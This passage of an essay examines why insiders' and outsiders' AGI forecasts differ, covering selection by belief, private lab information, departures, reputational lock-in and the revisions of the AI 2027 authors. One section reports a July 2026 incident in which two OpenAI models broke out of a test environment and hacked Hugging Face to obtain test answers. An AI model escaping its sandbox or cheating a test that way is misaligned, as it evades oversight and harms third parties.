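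A companion page, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, shows that in 2015 the forecasts of the two groups' most optimistic members were only about five years apart, while those of their least optimistic members were at least sixty years apart. Selection would produce roughly this pattern if doubters stayed out of AGI research, although forecasts of distant dates tend to spread out more anyway.

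AI Impacts reasoned that the gap between the groups was probably an upper limit on the selection bias, since several other factors could have contributed to it. Most of the bias should be in the smaller group. The illustrative model shows the same pattern, with joiners 23 points above the overall average and the much larger group of outsiders only 4 points below it. Sorting people into groups is harmless by itself but distorts the public picture when one group makes most of the predictions. Of the 41 statements in the collection since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. AI Impacts concluded that the published predictions were probably too early by roughly decades.

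It also conceded that it could not rule out expertise as the explanation, and later events have made that concession more important. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that AI researchers in general have tended to be too pessimistic about progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Some of what looked like bias among the AGI researchers may therefore have been insight, though the 2026 review still lists the over-representation of optimists as a limitation of expert surveys.

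Belief can also affect who gives an opinion. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* points out that people who volunteer public predictions have shorter timelines than those surveyed more randomly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes a much older survey, quotes Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI, who refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire".

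The survey team then chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to reply. Only three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their own group. This gives no sign that the majority who didn't reply were sceptics, but three is a very small sample, and a sceptic as firm as Dreyfus would presumably have ignored the second request too.

### A company and a conference

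In April 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company, surveyed its own staff. Twenty-three people replied, and 18 gave usable answers about when AGI would arrive. Most chose either 2030 or 2035, probably because they had anchored on the Metaculus forecast of 2031. The median respondent put the chance that AI would escape human control and cause human extinction at 70%.

One reader argued that nobody should change their mind because of the survey of Conjecture's staff. Connor Leahy had founded the company expecting AGI soon, and companies tend to attract people who agree with their founders, so the results would have been much the same whether or not AGI was near. The reader added that similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. The argument is sound for the headline figures. Conjecture's staff could still have had good reasons for their views, but an outsider could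 not judge those reasons from the figures alone.

A more recent survey has the same weakness. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) forecast when AI would be able to automate over 90% of jobs, and their median answer was 2033. The organisers acknowledged that the group probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved attention. A commenter added that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety, and that those worried about present harms usually call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

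The answers were also close together, as the selection model predicts, with half falling between 2031 and 2036. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, according to one commenter's reading of a chart. That survey asked about a more demanding milestone, the automation of all tasks or occupations, so selection does not explain all of the difference in spread.

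### Recent panels: industry is not the same as the labs

Recent panels have not found the large gap between AI companies and everyone else that selection by belief should produce. In the first three rounds of its panel, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. The institute saw no systematic difference between the groups.

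But only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The other 56 may have been ordinary members of the profession. The heads of the labs differed from the experts much more. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI that was better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Both dates are more than 20 years earlier than the experts' median of 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey.

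Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, and the groups differed little from one another compared with the disagreement within each. Among the industry and policy specialists together, the middle half of estimates for the chance of slow AI progress by 2030 ranged from 16.5% to 60%. A workplace that admitted only believers would not produce such a range. Here too, though, the industry sample included well-funded start-ups and companies that only apply frontier models. The survey also took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, so the respondents had selected themselves in another way.

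*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that the divide may lie between safety researchers and other experts, including those in industry. Field asked 111 experts to rate on a scale from 1 to 5 whether existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. Safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and industry staff 2.29. This makes sense if selection is strongest where a belief is the reason for doing the job. An engineer can improve a company's software without any opinion about AGI, but few people would devote a career to the dangers of a technology they thought impossible.

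The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so the averages are rough. Field also found that the people least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophic risks. A single survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people more concerned or whether people who are already concerned are more likely to seek them out.

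In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants at frontier labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join these labs. One participant said that people in the labs remember the objections of two and four years ago and how they turned out to be false. This could be genuine learning, or a story that colleagues pass on to recruits. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

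Universities may instead select for scepticism. One interviewee called scepticism a cultural habit of academia, where people who do not criticise seem to know too little. In early 2025, over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI (Fortune, 2025). If believers leave universities for the labs, the remaining academics will be more sceptical on average even if none of them has learned anything new, so their views are not a neutral standard for judging the labs.

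### How much insiders know that outsiders do not

The strongest alternative explanation to selection is that insiders have more information. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated that the private information from a job at a frontier lab would be as useful to him as seeing everything he would otherwise know about 2.5 months early. Lab employees he asked informally gave a similar median.

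According to Shlegeris, employees know most about how their company trains models to behave well, which problems arise and how far they can trust the people in charge. He considers this the most valuable inside information, but it bears more on safety than on dates. Employees also see new models early. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. An outsider who had known of either would have made better forecasts. Competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them.

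He thinks technical secrets matter least. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew an important result about how to balance a model's size against its training data before DeepMind published it, and knowing it would have helped outsiders predict progress. But models whose weights anyone can download are not far behind the best closed ones, which suggests that the labs have few decisive secrets. Employees also lack inside knowledge of other companies and don't see everything at their own, and the public response to ChatGPT surprised the people who built it.

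Shlegeris is unusually well connected. He hears rumours and talks to lab researchers all the time, so an ordinary outsider is more than 2.5 months behind. He was also judging how useful the information is for making AI safe, not for predicting AGI.

Even so, his figure gives a rough idea of how large a gap private information could explain. Insiders keep learning new secrets, so they can stay ahead indefinitely, but their forecasts should differ from outsiders' by about as much as forecasts move in 2.5 months. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median moved by 13 years in about one exceptionally eventful year, or a little under three years for every 2.5 months. The median was 2033 at the existential-risk meeting and 2050 among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, a gap of 17 years. Their definitions of AGI differ, and many people at the meeting did not work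 at a lab, so private information probably explains only a small part of the gap.

This conclusion may not last. Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, as competition forces quick releases, and then perhaps to grow a lot. If one company's AI systems sped up its research and it pulled clearly ahead, it would have less reason to release its best models. Companies may also sell finished products that reveal little about the models inside them. If progress accelerates, two months of foresight will cover much more progress than it does now.

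An incident in July 2026 showed that such a gap can exist. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of them was a research prototype, more capable than OpenAI's newest public model, that the company had never intended to release. The public learned of this prototype because it had caused a security breach. When insiders' forecasts suddenly move away from everyone else's, an outsider should therefore consider private information a more likely explanation than the 2.5-month estimate alone would suggest.

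### Who leaves, and what they take with them

Departures change a group's average belief just as arrivals do. In the illustrative model, suppose the joiners who put the chance of AGI below 50%, about two-fifths of the lab, later leave. The lab's average estimate then rises from 53% to 57%, although nobody has changed their mind.

In the best-known departures from AI labs, the people who left did not doubt that powerful AI was coming. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic, largely because they disagreed with OpenAI about how to develop it safely. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as AGI approached. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI smarter than humans, left a few weeks later, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products,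 and then joined Anthropic.

Such moves mostly shift people between organisations rather than out of the insider community. OpenAI lost some of its most worried staff, but they remained insiders. The moves probably had little effect on the community's forecasts of when AGI would arrive, since people on both sides of these disputes expected it fairly soon. Someone who leaves because they now think AGI is far off has little reason to announce it and may simply take another job. The public record of resignations therefore probably overrepresents people who left out of alarm, compared with those who left because they doubted AGI was near.

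People who leave a project can take private information with them, and sometimes that information is why they leave. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. But confidentiality agreements can keep former employees from speaking, so outsiders may see that someone has left without finding out what that person knew. In 2024, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, had signed a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks.

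### What *Pacing the Frontier* reveals about those who stay

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* shows that many worried people have stayed. It had 1,134 signatories the day it was published, all from companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A week later it had more than 1,300, as US congressman Josh Gottheimer noted in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026).

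The first day's list of signatories for *Pacing the Frontier* contains 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Roughly 7% of OpenAI's staff had signed. The other 93% may have disagreed, had no opinion or not heard about it in time. The letter shows that concern is common among senior researchers at rival companies, but not what a typical employee believes. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff could measure that.

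Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that people should heed such a strong consensus among bitter rivals as a warning. Their rivalry makes it less likely that the signatories were promoting a single company, but it does not make their beliefs independent, because the same expectations may have drawn them all into the field and they had all just read about the Hugging Face breach. Two non-profits also helped to organise the statement.

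The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasises that the signatories agree on less than the length of the list suggests. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done without care, but he signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not yet consider the current pace dangerous. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, gave a reason that outsiders can examine. A year earlier he wrote his own code, and now he instructs Anthropic's model Claude, which runs the experiments.

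Amodei signed the letter, and OpenAI published its own endorsement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees therefore had less to fear from their managers than the signatories of 2024 did, yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may simply value their privacy, but a list of only those willing to be named would have been about a quarter shorter.

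### Should forecasting groups hire by belief?

Organisations that study AI from outside the labs also have to decide whom to hire. The question became urgent in 2025, when three employees of Epoch AI left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Epoch had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and some people in effective altruism felt that money meant to reduce AI's risks had helped speed up AI development.

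Chris Leong argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that forecasting groups should be more careful about whom they employ. He valued diverse views as a counter to bias but thought that maintaining them depended on trust. If people less worried about AI used what they had learned to profit from faster progress, employers would hesitate to hire others like them. Another participant replied that if a group hires only people who believe in short timelines, its forecasts will simply reflect that choice. One of Mechanize's founders had said that AGI was 30 to 40 years away, so the people whose departure caused the dispute were also a source of disagreement with the prevailing view. An Epoch employee called Leong's attitude a recipe for an intellectual bubble.

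Leong answered that he did not want to screen people by their timelines. An employer could accept any forecast and still insist on rules about conflicts of interest. Someone could, for instance, expect AGI in 2060 and still oppose speeding it up. His critic thought that any rule strong enough to prevent another Mechanize would also deter people who did not share the community's outlook.

The selection model partly supports the critic, because screening for one attitude also selects for any belief correlated with it. At the existential-risk meeting, the correlation between later timelines and lower estimates of risk was weak, at 0.25. If an employer hired the most worried 16% of applicants from the illustrative profession, and worry had that correlation with forecasts, the average estimated chance of AGI within ten years would rise from 30% among applicants to about 36% among those hired.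 The true effect could be larger, because a correlation measured among people who already share many beliefs tends to understate the one in the wider population.

Financial incentives can also select forecasters by their beliefs. A participant in the same discussion worried that AI optimists can easily find lucrative opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic, while sceptics have few. Even a forecasting group that didn't screen for beliefs would lose some staff to start-ups and labs. The group could easily measure its own selection by asking every applicant for a timeline, hiding the answers from those who make hiring decisions, and later comparing the timelines of applicants who joined with those of applicants who did not.

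## Reputational lock-in: when changing one's mind is costly

Reputational lock-in occurs when people stand by a public position because abandoning it would hurt their reputation. A researcher who has told funders, employers and friends to expect AGI by 2030 may come to doubt that date and still have good reasons to keep quiet. People in an information cascade want only to be right, so modest new evidence can change what they say. Lock-in can survive even strong evidence, because the evidence doesn't reduce the harm to their reputation from speaking up.

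### Wrong in company or wrong alone

In the classic model, from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers who worry about what the job market thinks of their ability may ignore what they privately know and copy one another's investments. Copying is rational for the manager but bad for society. The key assumption, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding*, is that able people see parts of the same truth, so their signals tend to agree, while less able people see unrelated noise. An audience therefore has some reason to think that two people who agree are both able, even if both turn out to be wrong.

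Suppose Eve and then Frank predict whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each of them has a 50% chance of being an able forecaster, and neither knows whether they are. Able forecasters all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. Other forecasters receive signals no better than separate coin tosses. Once the outcome is known, the audience estimates the chance that Frank is able. If it assumes that both forecasts were honest, it reaches these estimates:

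| | Eve gave the same answer | Eve gave the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frank was right | 65% | 53% |
| Frank was wrong | 46% | 13% |

For example, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 if both are able, 0.1 if only one is, and 0.25 if neither is. The chance that Frank is able, given that both were wrong, is therefore

(0.2 + 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25) ≈ 46%.

If Frank is wrong alone, they cannot both be able, and his figure falls to 13%.

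Now suppose Eve has said yes and Frank's signal points to no. The two signals cancel, so he thinks both outcomes equally likely. The audience's estimate of him will average 33% if he says no and about 56% if he copies Eve. A shrewder audience would realise he was copying and leave its estimate at 50%, but he would still do better than by dissenting.

Frank then finds strong private evidence that Eve is wrong. In a cascade, he would contradict her as soon as he thought she was more likely wrong than right. If he cares only about his reputation with the first audience, he will keep agreeing with her until he is about 88% sure she is wrong.

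Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, corrected one part of the theory by showing that herding doesn't require able people's signals to be correlated, except in special cases. In the example, without that correlation the first audience would judge Frank only on whether he was right, so he would give whichever answer he thought more likely. He might still agree with Eve if opinion already favored her answer, but he would have no reason to keep agreeing once the evidence pointed the other way.

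The correlation is plausible in AI, where the leading forecasters study the same models and measurements. Someone who wrongly predicts AGI by 2030 along with most of the respected people in the field can say that the evidence misled everyone. A sceptic surrounded by sceptics has the same protection. But the model omits the rewards for standing out, and a little-known forecaster may have more to gain than to lose from a bold prediction.

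### Hidden doubts and excuses

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's wishes under social pressure. The idea extends to saying in public what one does not believe. Kuran used preference falsification to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Many people had hidden their opposition, and each became willing to show it once enough others had.

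The same thing could happen among ten researchers who all privately doubt a forecast. Suppose one will say so whatever the others do, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on. All ten eventually speak. But if the researcher who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, only the first ever speaks. An outsider would then see one dissenter and nine apparent believers, although nobody believes the forecast. Such a public consensus can collapse quickly even if it looks solid.

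People can also defend a belief against their own doubts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from nearly 300 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and asked many of them to explain the ones that failed. They said that the predicted event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that they had made the right mistake by erring on the safer side. Some of these excuses may have been true, but the experts used them much more readily to explain failures than to question successes.

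Tetlock could also check how far experts should have changed their minds, because he had asked them in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 75% confident in her view and says that an event has an 80% chance if she is right and a 20% chance if her rival is. Her confidence should then rise to about 92% if the event happens and fall to about 43% if it doesn't. When events went against them, Tetlock's experts tended to lower their confidence much less than their own estimates implied.

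### What a revision can cost in AI

AI companies can discourage their staff from speaking openly by controlling what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company had an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they expected the company to block. A former OpenAI researcher also told the magazine that claims about how good AI would become had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Such a policy would make insiders' public statements more optimistic than their private views.

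This evidence comes from anonymous former staff of one company, and the pressure may have eased by the time OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Money and friendship can also discourage people from changing their minds. A safety researcher who decides that AGI is 50 years away weakens the case for their own grant. An employee with shares in a frontier lab has a financial reason not to tell investors that the lab's technology will disappoint. Leaving for a university is expensive, since the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. In the Bay Area, changing one's mind may also mean disagreeing with one's partner, housemates and closest friends.

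These ties give people a motive not to change their minds, but they don't show how often people act on it. Direct admissions of social influence are rare, but Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has made one. He moved his median forecast for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

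### The writers of *AI 2027* change their dates

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo are a good test of lock-in because they put a year in the title of their best-known work. When they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, both already later than the title suggests. They have since kept a public record of their revisions, much of it in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

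Their later updates use two other milestones. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The most recent revision is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

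| Date | Revision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo: AGI from 2027 to 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic; probably also slower gains from pretraining, the first stage of training a model |
| July 2025 | Lifland: AGI from 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to their forecasting model; evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo: AGI to the end of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
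| November 2025 | Kokotajlo: AGI to around 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | Lifland: AGI to 2035 | Early results from a new forecasting model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo: AGI to December 2030 | None listed |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028; Lifland: a similar shift | Faster progress on METR's tests; the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
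| August 2026 | Both: slightly earlier | New methods based on programmers' productivity and AI companies' revenue |
| November 2026 | Both: superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The revisions of 2025 are evidence against strong lock-in. Each one moved Kokotajlo and Lifland further from the forecast that had made them famous, and most came with a reason that others could examine. The August revision, for example, drew on an analysis that Greenblatt (2025) published as *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought that AI might by then complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, but he found that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

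The forecasters' openness about revising their prediction drew unwelcome press coverage. The Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers reported that they had delayed it, and AI Futures Project complained that several articles exaggerated the change. Those articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median from the new model. The most likely year comes well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

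The November 2026 revision deserves more suspicion because it brought the writers back to the year in their title, but they had a specific reason for it. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. If METR's estimate was right, they had to revise their forecast substantially. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

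Karthik Tadepalli published an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings, but he soon decided that people were giving it too much weight. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he withdrew much of his endorsement. His earlier calculation had assumed that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster. He worked out that a company with such a speed-up would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its AI models. OpenAI's researchers had given much lower answers to a similar question, implying a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He also suspected that Anthropic had greatly increased the computing power it used for experiments, which would explain part of its progress.

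Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worried that some people were overreacting, but also thought many should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He asked why they had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about themselves. On Kuran's theory, they may have been waiting for a respected group to make short timelines easier to defend. But a cautious person could also have given the labs' statements little weight until outsiders had checked them.

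At least one forecaster, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. He still thought a shortage of computing power might prevent one. Such separate judgements are harder to explain by a wish to follow the crowd.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

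Eliezer Yudkowsky has made public predictions about dangerous technology since long before *AI 2027*. Ben Garfinkel reviewed some of them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* and argued that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He said the older beliefs had turned out to be wrong and others looked overconfident in hindsight. As a young man, for instance, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. In Garfinkel's view, Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

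Some readers thought it unfair to count the nanotechnology prediction, which they compared to a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that few young people respond to such a belief by founding an organisation and devoting years to the danger. He also thought the old prediction closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one about AI.

A fellow AI safety researcher objected more generally that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that those with clean records have often just avoided big claims. Scoring predictions this way also rewards people who repeat the consensus over those who state their independent impressions. He considered the community's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. That argument is weaker if much of the shift came from deference to Yudkowsky.

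Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and assigning accurate probabilities are different skills. He argued that the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of disaster was closer to 5% or 99%. But he conceded that he had picked the examples in his post because they came to mind first, should have explained this more clearly, and had not properly supported his main claim. He also said he would qualify or drop one example after two commenters suggested a more charitable reading of it.

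The dispute is better evidence of overconfidence than of lock-in. Yudkowsky held a different dramatic belief at each stage, so he did not simply cling to one forecast. To show lock-in, a critic would have to find beliefs he kept after strong evidence had turned against them, and Garfinkel did not choose his examples for that purpose. Garfinkel did point out that pioneers may become attached to their own theories, which is a reason to watch them closely. Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, publicly dismissed AI risk at first, then changed his mind and wrote about why he had been wrong.

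### Have the sceptics revised?

Sceptics have reputations to protect too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, but they gave no probabilities.

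*AI as Normal Technology* became the most influential thing either Arvind Narayanan or Sayash Kapoor had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and began turning it into a book, as they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The guide also argues that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, and that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to it. They wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and that even if it were achieved, external obstacles would stop it from leading to superintelligence.

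By November 2026 their emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation whose first question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They now say they take the possibility seriously, want early warning of its effects, and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's impact. They also report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, and that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced.

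The new essay calls AI transformative, which is consistent with the 2025 essay's comparison of AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor did change their position on recursive self-improvement, but gradually. A year before the new essay, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team had published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), which listed preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement as a policy aim. Because Narayanan and Kapoor had given no probabilities, nobody can measure how much their views have changed.

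People can reasonably hold a theory of slow AI adoption even as models improve, but the theory then needs some other test. Narayanan and Kapoor offered one by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an early comparison on a single question, in which two AI systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Similar forecasts on one unresolved question don't show which forecaster is better.

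The roboticist Rodney Brooks has submitted his forecasts to more frequent checks. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of dated predictions, and he has reviewed them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the tables. He said that few dated events remained and that many technologies had gone in directions nobody had expected. He will continue the annual reviews with five newer predictions about the direction of technology. Eight years of public scoring is a good record, but predictions without dates leave more room for the excuses that Tetlock described.

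Some doubters have shifted their views further. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AGI was not imminent. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Do published numbers lock people in?

Publishing a probability could make forecasters more stubborn, because critics can quote it back to them. It could also make revision easier, because moving from 30% to 40% is less embarrassing than taking seriously an idea one has called absurd.

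The cases here mostly suggest that numerical forecasts make it easier to admit error. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model could already do this for tasks of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, she called her forecasts much too conservative. Benjamin Todd also judged his own 2025 forecast too slow in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

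Tetlock's experts often defended missed forecasts by saying that the event would still happen, just later. Forecasters can also quantify such a delay, so that readers can see if it grows. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

None of this proves that publishing numbers makes people more flexible. People who are willing to admit mistakes may simply be more likely to publish numbers. People can also revise too little each time. From February 2025 to November 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later four times and then earlier three times. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at most one change of direction in seven moves would have been about 11%. This is weak evidence that he adjusted too cautiously,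 partly because a forecaster should move the date slightly later whenever time passes without much news. Even this rough test requires a forecaster to have published numbers.

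## How insiders' AI forecasts have fared against outsiders'

Cascades, selection by belief and reputational lock-in could all make insiders less accurate than outsiders. Enough forecasts have resolved since 2022 to test this. Almost everyone has underestimated how capable AI would become, and people further from the field have usually underestimated it more. The main exception is the leaders of the labs, who have more often overestimated how fast AI would advance.

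### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large, four-month direct comparison of superforecasters and domain experts. Hadshar and the institute count 80 superforecasters among the 169 participants, and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons, but the two groups hardly persuaded each other. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

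The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI. The first three rows are benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text. The last row is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

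| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters missed by more. Each row favours the domain experts by between two and four to one. The four rows are not independent tests, because the same rapid progress in language models lay behind all of them, so multiplying their ratios to get about 65 to 1 would overstate the evidence for the experts.

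On climate technology, the domain experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI results alone therefore can't show whether the experts knew more or just tended to expect faster progress.

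Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was still not enough to beat extending the trend. A median could not have helped much on the AI questions, because both groups erred in the same direction.

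"Domain expert" is a broader category than "insider" because it includes people who know a subject well but don't work at a frontier lab or on AI safety. The tournament therefore does not test how well frontier lab staff or AI safety researchers forecast.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The wider profession of AI researchers has answered a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey. Its combined answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

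The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers who were asked when the "every task" milestone would reach a 50% chance put it about 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities by fixed years, and their answers implied about 34 years. A gap of a decade or two between insiders' AGI forecasts and the profession's may therefore partly reflect differences in how the question was asked.

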